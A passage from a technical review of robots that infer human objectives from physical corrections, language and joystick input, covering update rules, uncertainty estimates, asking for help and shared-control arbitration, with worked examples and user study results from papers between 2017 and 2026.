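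This is a POMDP with θ as the hidden part, like Javdani's model of an operator with a hidden goal, except that θ can take any value in a continuous range, while Javdani's robot chose among a few objects. The person is again modeled as noisily rational. Losey and colleagues note that the assistance game is the most general version of the problem, and they cite hindsight optimization from shared autonomy, so by 2017 at least this group of roboticists was drawing on both assistance games and shared autonomy.

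No robot arm could solve the full model in time to respond to a push. Solvers at the time could not find exact solutions within a second even for a toy problem with a four-number state. An arm with seven joints needs fourteen numbers, a position and a speed for each joint, not counting the weights. Losey and colleagues therefore used hindsight optimization, and their robot never counts on the person's help when it plans. They also had the robot plan whole paths instead of choosing one action at a time.

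In their last simplification, which matters most here, the robot keeps only the most probable θ. Losey and colleagues wrote that it would ideally keep a full belief over θ. They derived their algorithm from a model of uncertainty, but when it ran on the arm it used a point estimate.

A push happens at one moment, while the objective scores a whole path, so the robot has to work out which path the person had in mind. It does this by bending its own plan in the direction of the push:

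ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h.

Here ξ_r is the planned path, ξ_h is the bent path, U_h is the push (zero except at the moment it happened), and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A spreads the change along the path. Suppose the path has five points, the two ends stay fixed, and μ is 1. With the matrix used in the experiments, a push of one unit on the middle point moves that point by 1 and its two neighbours by 0.5. Without this spreading, only the middle point would move, and the path would have a spike.

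The robot then compares the two paths. Let ΔΦ be the total of each feature along the bent path minus its total along the old one. After an approximation that avoids summing over every path the person might have wanted, the probability of the push depends on θ through

exp(θ · ΔΦ).

The robot's prior belief is a bell curve with variance α, centred on its current estimate θ̂. The most probable θ is the one that maximises

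θ · ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

new θ̂ = θ̂ + α ΔΦ.

If the push increases a feature, the robot raises the weight on that feature in proportion. It then plans a new path with the new weights and follows it under impedance control until the next push.

Losey and colleagues point out that Jain and colleagues had already used the same update rule between attempts. Losey's group added a derivation from a hidden objective and a way to apply the rule while the arm was moving.

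Changing the weights, rather than only the path, lets a robot apply a correction to later parts of the task. If someone pushes the robot closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table later. In a simulation where the person wanted coffee kept away from a laptop, the learning robot avoided the laptop without help after four corrections. A robot that changed its path after each push but did not change its objective needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

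### What the point estimate loses

By the tests of adoption, this robot infers its objective and updates it during the task, but it keeps no belief. It yields when someone pushes it because of the spring in the controller, and it would yield just as readily if it were certain of its objective.

When the robot is only choosing a path, it can plan with the average θ instead of the full belief, as long as it recalculates that average after every push. This follows from the averaging argument, because the reward is a weighted sum.

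One simulation by Losey and colleagues fits this reasoning. They compared a robot that used the point estimate with one that kept a belief over two possible objectives, each carrying a cup in a flat, simplified world. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumed, the normalised regret, a measure of lost reward, was 0.55 with the belief and 0.62 with the point estimate. They called this difference negligible compared with the gap between either robot and one that never learned. However, the problem was easy because there were only two candidate objectives, and the comparison did not test asking questions or taking precautions, for which a belief would be more useful.

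Under these approximations, corrections also don't reduce the robot's uncertainty, though they should. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(θ · ΔΦ) shifts it without narrowing it. Even if the robot had stored the whole curve, it would be as uncertain after a hundred pushes as before the first, and it would react to the hundredth as strongly as to the first.

### One push, two features

People find it hard to push a seven-jointed arm exactly as they intend. Suppose the features are the cup's closeness to the table and its uprightness, and the robot's weights start at (0, 0.5), so its objective rewards keeping the cup upright but not keeping it low. The person wants weights of (0.5, 0.5) and presses the arm down. The push raises closeness by 0.4 but also tilts the cup, lowering uprightness by 0.2.

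With α = 1, updating both weights gives

(0, 0.5) + (0.4, −0.2) = (0.4, 0.3).

The robot has learned most of the person's preference about height. It has also learned to give less weight to avoiding coffee spills, which Losey and colleagues call unintended learning. Its next path may tilt the cup further, and the person then has to push again to correct it.

In their 2018 paper, Bajcsy and colleagues assumed that the person means to change only one feature with each push. Ideally, someone who wants to change one weight pushes so that the features change as they would if the robot replanned with that weight altered. The robot should therefore find the weight whose effect best matches the change it measured. Computing those effects takes too long during a task, so the researchers assumed that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that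 changed most. In the example, the weights become (0.4, 0.5), and the robot still keeps the cup upright.

The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the same downward push raises closeness by 0.2 and lowers uprightness by 0.4, the robot updates only uprightness, and the weights become (0, 0.1). The robot has learned nothing about height and now gives almost no weight to avoiding spills. Updating both would have given (0.2, 0.1), which is at least partly right.

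A simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body by mistake had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all features at once, and 3.56 when it updated one feature at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the robot behaved identically under both methods.

### Two studies with people

Losey and colleagues first tested whether learning from pushes helped. Ten members of the Berkeley university community, all with technical backgrounds, worked with a seven-jointed robot arm that carried a cup to a table. In each of three tasks the robot began with a wrong objective, so it let the cup tip, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Participants corrected the robot both when it learned from each push and when it used impedance control alone.

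The researchers could not measure what each participant wanted, so they chose the objective themselves and showed participants the path the robot should take. They measured how hard and how long participants pushed during each 15-second movement, and how far the relevant feature was from its ideal value. The learning robot did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001 for each).

Participants also thought the learning robot understood them better. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 5.1 for understanding and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the other robot. One participant said the learning robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about".

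However, they did not find it more predictable. Another participant thought a hard enough push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode" in which it did things correctly, which is a reasonable description of a robot replanning its whole path after one push.

These effects are large, but the comparison was with a robot that could not learn. It shows that letting people change the robot's objective is better than keeping it fixed. It gives no evidence that the robot needs to represent its uncertainty, since neither robot did.

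The second study compared the two update rules. Twelve people took part, eleven of them with technical backgrounds. In one task the robot carried the cup too high but at the right angle. In the other, both the height and the angle were wrong.

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better with one feature at a time |
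| Final error in cup angle | Smaller with one at a time | Smaller with one at a time |
| Final error in height | Larger with one at a time | Smaller with one at a time |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |

The new rule prevented accidental changes to the cup's angle. The reason it did worse on height in the simpler task is not settled. One possible explanation, based on the example above, is that some downward pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot ignored the change in height that the person intended.

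Despite the better learning, the rules did not differ significantly overall in the regret of the paths the robot followed, or in how hard or how long people pushed. Participants thought that the one-at-a-time robot updated its objective more correctly (p = 0.031) and left them less to undo (p < 0.01), but they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it or find its mistakes easier to reverse. Their ratings may partly reflect what they expected, because they knew which rule the robot was using and the researchers had explained the difference beforehand.

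### Putting the belief back

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) restored the robot's measure of its own uncertainty about what the person wants. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot carrying coffee away from a laptop near a table. The new path avoids both, so a robot with only a point estimate of the person's objective learns to avoid both. But the person may be happy for the coffee to cross the table, so the robot should be confident about avoiding the laptop and unsure about avoiding the table.

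They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. It stores an estimate of each weight along with the variance of that estimate. For a single weight with variance V, and ignoring any drift in what the person wants, the update is

new θ̂ = θ̂ + G ΔΦ, where G = VH / (H²V + N),

and the new variance is (1 − GH)V. N is the noise in people's corrections, and H is how much the feature would change along the best path if the weight changed slightly.

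The gain G replaces the constant α and changes with the evidence. If V, H and N all start at 1, the first correction has a gain of 0.5 and halves the variance. The second has a gain of one third and lowers the variance to one third. Each correction moves the estimate less than the one before. If the laptop is so far from the path that changing its weight would make no difference, H and the gain are both 0, so the correction changes neither the robot's estimate of that weight nor its uncertainty about it. The full filter also lets the weights drift a little between corrections, because people may not know exactly what they want.

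Losey and O'Malley found two uses for the variance. While the person is still available to correct it, the robot can choose the starting position, or virtual scene, in which a correction will reduce its uncertainty most. It can choose before the person does anything because the new variance depends on the scene and not on the correction. A robot equally unsure about the laptop and the table started between them, while one less sure about the table started nearer to it. Although the robot doesn't ask a question in words, it acts on its uncertainty to get information, which hindsight optimization could never make it do.

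Once nobody is there to correct it, the robot can use the variance to be careful. It takes its best estimate, adds alternatives one standard deviation away in each direction, and looks for the path with the highest worst-case score across them. Suppose crossing the table saves time, and the robot estimates its value to the person as 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1. Going round is worth 0. A robot that maximises the average crosses the table, but a cautious one calculates that crossing could be worth −0.8 and goes round. The cautious robot uses the spread of its belief, but it departs from the fourth test as written because it plans for the worst plausible case instead of weighting every case by its probability.

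In simulations, the robot with the filter learned faster than the one with a point estimate. Choosing its own scenes helped most when it had already learned one preference well but not the other. The result is more convincing because the simulated people made biased corrections that violated the filter's assumptions, but no real people took part. Unlike Bajcsy's arm, which had no belief but could change course halfway through a task, these robots learned between attempts, as Jain's did, and so could not use their belief until the next attempt.

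### Corrections that belong together

Both methods treat each correction as a separate piece of evidence, which can badly mislead a robot when someone cannot fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. A person wants the bag on the dry side and doesn't want the arms to squeeze or stretch it, but can only push one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm the right way but distorts the bag, and the second moves the other arm the same way and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone concludes that the person doesn't mind the bag being distorted.

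Li and colleagues score the whole series of corrections under each candidate objective:

D(θ) = Σ δᵐ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ; θ) − γ Σ ‖pushₜ‖², summed over the m corrections.

R(ξₜ; θ) is the reward of the path after correction t, and γ sets the penalty for effort. The factor δ, usually less than 1, makes earlier paths count for less, so an early correction can make one aspect of the path worse as long as later ones make up for it.

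The robot then compares this score with D*(θ), the best possible score for the same number of corrections. The probability of the corrections is proportional to exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)). Suppose the person's two pushes score 4 under "reach the dry side and protect the bag", where the best possible pair would score 4.5. Under "reach the dry side" alone they score 5, but the best pair would score 6.5, because someone who didn't care about the bag could have pushed more effectively. The second objective gives the higher raw score, but the pushes are closer to the best possible score under the first. The likelihoods are therefore proportional to e^−0.5 for the first objective and e^−1.5 for the second, so a robot that initially considered them equally likely gives the first a probability of 0.73.

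Finding D* is slow because the robot must search over both when to push and how. Li and colleagues computed D* beforehand for each candidate objective, which left only a quick calculation during the task. This limits the robot to choosing from a short, predefined list of objectives.

Nine people corrected a pair of real robot arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each, and the robot chose among three possible objectives. It identified the right one 82 per cent of the time when it considered the whole series of corrections, 53 per cent when it waited until the end and looked only at the final path, and 31 per cent when it treated each correction separately, which is about the same as random guessing.

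In another experiment, fifteen people used the arrow keys in a web browser to steer simulated robots. With one robot, people could fix nearly everything, so the final path was about as informative as the whole series of corrections. The final path was much less informative when there were two robots. Interpreting corrections together seems to help in tasks where neither a single correction nor the final path can show everything the person wants.

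### A push that no known objective explains

All these robots assume that the person cares about something on the list of features. Suppose a robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. Someone pushes the arm sideways, away from their body, and it happens to drop a little. The robot infers that they want the cup lower and moves it closer to the table. Keeping a belief over possible objectives does not prevent this mistake, just as it does not when the person's goal is missing from the list of goals.

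Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, made the robot check whether the push was a sensible way of getting the change it produced. They adapted an idea from work on predicting pedestrians, where a robot trusted its predictions less when a person's movements fitted its model badly. Like the later shared-autonomy robot that detected missing goals, this robot estimates β, but it does so from the effort in a single push:

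β̂ = n / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, n is its number of dimensions (seven for an arm with seven joints), and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person's push was nearly that gentle, the denominator is small and β̂ is large.

For example, a push of 5 units sideways and 1 down has ‖u‖² = 26. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so ‖u*‖² = 1 and β̂ = 7/50, or 0.14, which means the push makes little sense as an attempt to lower the cup. A push of 1 unit down and only 0.5 sideways makes good sense as such an attempt, and its β̂ is 14.

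To learn which values of β̂ count as low, the researchers asked twelve people to correct the arm once per movement and told them which feature to change. They then computed β̂ both for a robot that knew about that feature and for one that did not. The values were significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature (p = 0.0017), and pushes aimed at unknown features mostly gave values near zero. These pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things the participants did not intend to teach it.

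The robot uses these results to estimate w, the probability that a push concerned something it knows about, and scales its update accordingly:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + α w ΔΦ.

With w = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with w = 0 the robot learns nothing. If a β̂ of 0.14 is four times as common among pushes about unknown features, and both kinds of push are equally likely beforehand, w is about 0.2. The height weight then moves by a fifth of the usual amount. (The full formula also takes into account how well the change in features fits each explanation.)

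Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study with twelve new participants, who corrected the height or the angle of a cup in four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot had no feature for what they were correcting, the new method had significantly lower regret than the old one (p = 0.001). When the robot did have the feature, the two methods were practically indistinguishable (p = 0.9991), so the check did no noticeable harm when it wasn't needed. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids making things worse but still doesn't do what the person asked.

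### From pushes to demonstrations

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, report the same user study and extend the method to full demonstrations. Because a robot can analyse a demonstration afterwards, it has time to keep a joint belief over θ and β. If every θ fits badly, the robot assigns most of the probability to low values of β, where all objectives explain the person's behaviour equally poorly. Its belief about θ therefore stays close to its prior.

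They also suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification whenever β is low for every objective it can represent. Such a robot would pass the fifth test, and for an unusually good reason. It would ask because the right objective might be missing from its list, rather than because it is unsure which listed objective is right, as is usually the case. However, the user study tested only the reduced updates, not the questions.

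Twelve people guided the robot's arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. When they tried to avoid a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which it had no feature for, β was consistently low.

Two further cases went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the participant cared about the laptop. Other participants took a shorter route that ignored the laptop, so the robot's confidence fell when it combined all twelve demonstrations. A single owner who always took the first route would not have provided that evidence. The same weakness appears when a spoon lies behind the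 cup.

In the other case, the robot made the opposite mistake and treated single demonstrations as noisy although it had the right feature. That feature was total distance from the table, and the best path by that measure drops to the table at once and skims along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually because that looked natural, so the robot needed the whole set of demonstrations to identify the objective clearly. A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing or that the designer defined it differently from the way people think about it.

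### Teaching the robot a new feature

A robot that detects a missing feature still needs a way to obtain it. Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features helps only with those a designer can foresee. Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model, but that a single correction contains far too little information for this. For example, a sideways push could concern the person's body, the edge of the table or a sleeping cat.

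In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Andreea Bobu, Marius Wiggert and colleagues (2021) changed what the robot asks the person to provide when it cannot explain a correction. The person teaches it the missing feature by guiding the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach distance from the body, they might start with the cup beside them and move it steadily away. Each movement ranks many positions by the strength of the feature, and the robot trains a small neural network to reproduce that ranking. It then adds the network's output to its features and learns a weight for it from the person's corrections.

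This lets people extend the set of objectives a robot can consider, which updating within a fixed list cannot do. It takes more effort than a push, and the person must be able to isolate the feature by moving the arm. It also begins only after the robot has detected that something is missing, so it would not have helped the robot that misinterpreted concern about someone's clothes as concern about a laptop.

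## Robots with learned and pretrained models, 2018 to 2026

The designers of every robot described so far had to write down a list of goals or a set of features in advance. From about 2018, researchers began to replace these with neural networks trained on data. A few years later they added large language models and vision-language models already trained on text and pictures from the internet. A neural network can represent a belief about what a person wants, but a designer can also train one to turn joystick inputs directly into movements without specifying what the person might be trying to do.

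### Assistance without a list of goals

Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine did almost exactly that in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their main test was a video game in which a human pilot had to land a spacecraft at a site visible to the pilot but not to the software assistant.

The assistant's neural network takes the game state and the pilot's current input and estimates Q(a), the total reward that would follow each available action a. It learns these values by trial and error with a pilot at the controls. Part of the reward is for things any pilot wants, such as not crashing, and part is for reaching the site this pilot has in mind.

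If the assistant always took the action with the highest value, the pilot's steering would have little visible effect, and the pilot might stop steering carefully. The assistant needs that steering, since it is the only clue to where the site is. So the assistant discards the poor actions and picks whichever remaining one is closest to the pilot's own. It keeps an action if

Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α)(Q_max − Q_min),

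where Q_max and Q_min are the best and worst values available, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the assistant tolerates. Suppose thrusting left is worth 2, straight up 8 and right 10. With α = 0.4, an action has to be worth at least 4.8 more than the worst one, which rules out left. A pilot who presses left gets upward thrust instead. At α = 1 the assistant always obeys.

Twelve people played the game. Assisted pilots crashed less often and reached the right site more often. Four more people flew a real quadrotor in a smaller trial.

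The belief remains in this system in an implicit form. In training, pushes to the left mostly occurred when the site was on the left, so the network learns to value actions that would suit such a site. If it learns well, its value for each action is roughly an average over the possible sites, weighted by how often each one occurred with that input. Javdani's robot arm computed a similar average explicitly, but nobody can read the probabilities out of Reddy's network. The assistant therefore can't report that it is uncertain between two sites, and its designer can't use that uncertainty to trigger a question. When a designer does have a list of goals, the method can use it by inferring the goal separately and passing it to the network.

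Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, place Reddy's assistant in a line of work that corrects people's actions without inferring their goals. Several later systems in this line learn expert movements from recordings, then adjust a person's noisy commands towards them. These systems correct individual movements well, but they may struggle with tasks the recordings don't cover. Because they don't infer a goal, they also can't plan several steps towards one.

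### When a planner should ask for help

Language models brought a different kind of robot that takes an instruction in words and plans its own steps. If someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the planner has to choose one or ask. In *Robots That Ask for Help*, Allen Ren and colleagues (2023) developed a way for the planner to decide whether to ask.

Ren and colleagues' planner first prompts a language model for several possible next steps, then presents them as a multiple-choice question with an extra option for "none of these". Each option's score is the probability the model gives it. Language models can give high probabilities to wrong answers, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the option is right nine times out of ten. The researchers therefore calibrated the scores with a statistical method called conformal prediction.

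The designer collects practice situations, marks the right option in each, and records the model's score for it. With 99 situations and an acceptable error rate of 15 per cent, the threshold for keeping an option is the 85th highest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.85 = 85. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least that high. If new situations resemble the practice ones, the right option will be among those kept at least 85 per cent of the time on average, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. A poor model lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

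The robot acts if exactly one option scores above a threshold and otherwise asks the person. If the threshold is 0.2 and three options score 0.48, 0.41 and 0.06, the first two pass, so the robot asks the person to choose between them. If the scores were 0.81, 0.13 and 0.06, it would carry out the first option.

In simulation and on real robots, the calibrated planners chose correctly about as often as the researchers had specified and needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the alternatives. Ren and colleagues achieved this with an existing language model, without retraining it.

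This is the clearest pass so far on the fifth test of adoption, whether uncertainty can make the robot ask. But the rule for asking ignores how good or bad the outcomes would be. In the earlier drinks example, a robot that is 81 per cent sure would average 6.2 by acting and 9 by asking, so it should ask, but under the threshold rule it acts. If the right drink is worth only +1 and the wrong one 0, while asking still subtracts 1, even the robot with scores of 0.48 and 0.41 does better by guessing than by asking. The designer can set a lower error rate for a dangerous kitchen, but that rate then applies to every decision made there.

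The scores also combine uncertainty about what the person wants, such as which bowl they mean, with uncertainty about facts, such as whether a metal bowl can go in a microwave. The person is the best source on the first, but may be no better informed than the robot about the second.

### A sentence and a push together

Ren's planner uses words to choose among whole actions, while *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to interpret physical corrections. A push shows the robot how far to move but not why. Words such as "stay away from the cones" supply the reason, though they don't specify a distance. Andreea Bobu, a coauthor, had previously worked on robots that detect missing features.

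QuickLAP treats the sentence as a noisy observation of θ, the weights that describe the person's preferences. Nobody can write down the probability of every sentence a person with given preferences might say, so a language model interprets the sentence. It receives the sentence, a description of the scene, the robot's current weights, and ΔΦ, the change in each feature that the push caused. In a first pass, it marks which features the person is talking about. In a second, it outputs a suggested change μ in the weight of each of those features, along with a measure of confidence.

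For each feature, the robot then combines the push and the sentence in one step, which simplifies to

new θ̂ = θ̂ + [Vσ² / (V + σ²)] ΔΦ + [V / (V + σ²)] μ.

V is how freely the weight may change, and it is large for features the person mentioned and close to zero for the rest. σ² is the noise the robot attributes to the sentence, and it is small when the language model is confident. The robot therefore relies mainly on μ when the sentence is clear and on the push when it is vague.

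In the earlier cup example, a push meant only to lower the cup also tilted it, and changed the robot's weights for closeness to the table and uprightness from (0, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.3). Now suppose the person also says "keep it lower". The language model marks only closeness as relevant, so V is 1 for that feature and 0.01 for uprightness, and it suggests raising closeness by 0.5, with σ² = 0.25. The new closeness weight is

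0 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48,

and uprightness stays at almost exactly 0.5. If the person had only said "careful!", both features might have counted as relevant with σ² = 9, and the push would have had nine tenths of its usual effect on each.

According to the abstract, reward error was over 70 per cent lower than with baselines that use only the push or combine the two more crudely. The reduction varies a lot between tasks. In a simulated driving scene with a cone and a puddle, error fell from 0.594 with the push alone to 0.076 (87 per cent). In a simulated robot-arm task, it fell from 0.102 to 0.044 (56 per cent).

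In these simulations, the push added little once the language model had received it as input. A version that used only the suggested change μ did about as well as the full method, with an error of 0.043 on the arm task. But the simulated people spoke in terms that matched the robot's features, and real people often didn't. Fifteen non-expert drivers corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel while talking to it, and said things like "move to the right lane", for which the car had no feature. One told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. With these drivers, the full method learned more accurately than the language-only version (p = 0.015) and the push-only version (p = 0.040). The drivers also ranked it above both, and found it more understandable and collaborative than the push-only version, though not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

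Abi Nader and colleagues showed participants the driving they should teach, as Losey's group had done with paths for the arm. The study therefore measured how well people could convey an assigned preference. The arithmetic is instant, but recording the sentence, transcribing it and calling the language model twice took roughly three to six seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 40 to 80 metres.

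QuickLAP fails the second test. It derives a bell curve over the weights but keeps only the peak and plans with that single estimate. The next correction starts again with a V that depends only on what the person mentions, so the robot is no more certain after ten corrections than after one. Bajcsy's arm had the same limitation in 2017, and although language has since made each update far better informed, the robot still has no lasting measure of its uncertainty.

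### Goals that nobody listed

The most persistent problem in shared autonomy was that a person's goal might be missing from the robot's list of possible goals. Language models can partly solve this because they contain a good deal of information about what people do in kitchens. In Fu and colleagues' system, a language model repeatedly updates the list while the person works. For instance, it can add "put food in the oven" once someone has opened the oven.

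They describe this as a particle filter, a standard method for tracking something hidden by keeping a set of guesses, called particles, and reweighting them as evidence arrives. Here each particle is a goal. The system asks the language model for many suggestions in parallel, groups those that mean the same thing, and stops when

1 − (goals suggested only once) / (total suggestions) ≥ 0.95.

After 20 suggestions, for example, it can stop if only one goal has come up just once. It then drops that goal and gives each of the others a starting probability proportional to how often the model suggested it.

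Joystick inputs update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. For each goal, the robot computes the direction it would move to help and scores how closely the person's input matches it, from −1 for opposite to +1 for identical. Suppose two goals start out equally likely and score 0.9 and 0.1. If β is 1, the first becomes e^0.8, or 2.2, times as likely as the second, which gives it a probability of 0.69. A second such input raises it to 0.83. The robot begins to help when a goal's probability exceeds 0.8, but it contributes only a tenth of the movement, so the person can always override it. If the person is pushing away from every goal on the list, the robot gives no help, and the language model takes this into account when it writes the next list.

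Twelve people used the system on tabletop tasks that it had not been told about. When it also had no ready-made skills for a task, it rewrote its skills from the person's movements and succeeded every time by the third attempt. Success rates and total times were similar to those with a plain joystick, but people spent less of the time steering. Eleven of the twelve preferred the system to the alternatives, and the other preferred the plain joystick.

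Participants told one of the alternatives, SAPS, the goal out loud, so it didn't have to infer it. Eight of the twelve still ranked it last, and users said it "often resisted their inputs". Another, CASPER, picked a single likely goal and took over the task, and people complained that it kept interrupting with the wrong goal. Giving a robot the goal clearly isn't enough to make it pleasant to work with, and Fu's system was probably popular as much because it interfered little as because of its open-ended list.

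The list is open-ended, but it includes only goals that the language model generates more than once. This filter removes noise, but it also removes unusual wishes. Fu and colleagues give putting a sponge in the microwave as an example of a valid but unlikely goal, and some people do microwave damp sponges to disinfect them. Someone who wants to do this may have to finish without the robot's help. The robot also helps with only the most likely goal, so it fails the fourth test, as the predict-then-act robots of 2012 did.

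Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDER*, get their list from a depth camera instead. Their software finds regions that the robot's gripper could grasp, without naming any of them, and shifts probability between them as the arm moves. On recordings of 20 steps in tasks such as making tea and fetching medicine, it always settled on the right set of candidates. It took 3.7 seconds on average, with nearly 50 seconds left before the first grasp. That would be plenty of time to help, but GUIDER doesn't yet do so. Each experiment used recordings of a single operator.

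### Turning doubt into control

In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) made the robot's share of control depend continuously on how uncertain it was, whereas Fu's system switches its help on at a threshold. At an Amazon robotics laboratory, people used a game controller to pick items out of a box, while the robot used their joystick input and gaze to infer which of six items they wanted.

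The measure of uncertainty is entropy, divided by its largest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1:

Ĥ = −Σ b(g) ln b(g) / ln n, summed over the n goals.

The robot looks for positions p that keep the following cost low, where p_h is the position the person is asking for:

Ĥ ‖p − p_h‖² + (1 − Ĥ) Σ b(g) ‖p − g‖².

When the robot has no idea which item the person wants, Ĥ is 1 and it simply follows the joystick. When it is certain, Ĥ is 0 and it goes to the item by itself. In between, if nothing limits how the arm moves, the lowest cost is at

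p = Ĥ p_h + (1 − Ĥ) Σ b(g) g.

The last part of this formula is the average position of the goals, which also caused problems for Hauser's planner. If the robot has narrowed six items down to two equally likely ones, Ĥ is only 0.39, so the robot takes 61 per cent of the control and steers towards a point halfway between the two. If one item has probability 0.5 and the other five have 0.1 each, Ĥ is 0.84 and the robot takes 16 per cent, even though its best guess is just as likely to be right as in the first case. Entropy measures how much the robot has ruled out, which is not always a good guide to whether the robot can usefully move.

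Twenty people tried the method and two others, with these average results for each item.

| | Entropy sets control | Help near a preset target | Help weighted by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to pick an item | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Distance the hand travelled | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input (summed) | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

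The second method knew the target from the start but left the person in charge until the hand was close. Genua and colleagues have good evidence that early help saves time, even compared with late help that is certain to be aimed at the right target. People also felt about as much in control with early help as with late help, unlike the participants in Javdani's grasping study. But neither comparison method used the same inference with a different rule for sharing control, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from using entropy and how much from eye tracking.

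All these methods give the robot more control as it becomes surer of the goal, which makes sense only if the robot can do the job. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, kept the two kinds of doubt apart. In their system, a vision-language model estimates p, the probability that the person wants the task the robot is currently helping with, from a list of five. A second model turns camera images and the chosen instruction into arm movements. To estimate its ability, the robot asks this second model for four versions of the same movement. If they scatter or jerk about, its confidence k in its own skill is low. The robot's share of control is

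1 / (1 + exp(−[5(pk − 0.4) − δ])),

where δ measures how much the robot and the person disagree about direction.

If they agree and the confidences p and k are both 0.9, the robot takes 89 per cent of the control. If p stays at 0.9 but k falls to 0.2, it takes 25 per cent. A version that ignored k would take 92 per cent in both cases.

Twelve people moved and stacked small objects, half the time with objects the robot had not trained on. They succeeded in 83 per cent of trials under manual control and 92 per cent with the full method. They succeeded in 44 per cent with the version that considered only their intent, which took control based on a fairly confident estimate of what they wanted. Everyone did the manual trials first, so practice may explain some of the difference between 83 and 92 per cent. Practice can't explain the low rate of 44 per cent, because the order of the assisted methods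 was balanced.

### Asking, and provoking an answer

Unlike the shared-control systems of 2026 described above, the robot cook in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) asks the person a question when it is unsure. The person might say "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and fetch some oats. A language model then proposes dishes that fit what the person said and did, scores them, and revises the list after every step.

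The robot asks a question when the entropy of its belief over n plausible dishes is greater than C ln n, where C is a penalty for interrupting. C is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which keeps the robot from asking too often. Suppose there are four plausible dishes, but the robot gives two of them a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is 0.69 and ln 4 is 1.39, so the robot waits until C is below 0.5. It then picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. For example, "Warm or chilled?" would distinguish oatmeal from a fruit parfait.

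The robot decides whether to ask a question based only on how uncertain it is, then picks the question it expects to be most informative. When it is very unsure, it will therefore interrupt even if none of its questions would help much. Still, this design comes closer than any other here to passing all five tests. It infers an open-ended goal, keeps several possibilities, updates them as the cooking goes on, and scores each action against all the plausible dishes before choosing. In simulated cooking, it made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only words or only actions. The trials with a physical robot were a proof of concept.

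The same Yale group also built robots that infer a person's goal without asking. In Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, the robot looks for "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. For each situation, it predicts what someone with each goal would do, measures the difference between the predictions for every pair of goals, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and adds up the results. Suppose the person is making pancakes, muffins or an omelette. If every recipe calls for a different next step, the total is 3. If the pancakes and muffins both need the batter mixed next, it is 2. The robot plans several moves ahead to find actions that lead the person to a revealing situation without delaying the meal.

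The idea resembles that of the autonomous car that nudges towards another driver to see how they react, but the kitchen robot has to be useful at the same time. Ghose and colleagues found that a robot that mainly sought information took many wrong actions in the kitchen. Their own robot identified the right meal earlier and more accurately, from a fixed list of up to 30.

They used the same method for a game of hide-and-seek, in which the robot had to catch a person trying to get away. It caught people faster by steering them towards places where their next move would reveal their strategy. The robot infers what the person wants in order to prevent it, and its own objective never changes. So having an uncertain belief about someone's goal doesn't make a robot helpful. Russell's first principle, that the machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, is a separate requirement.

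### General reward models

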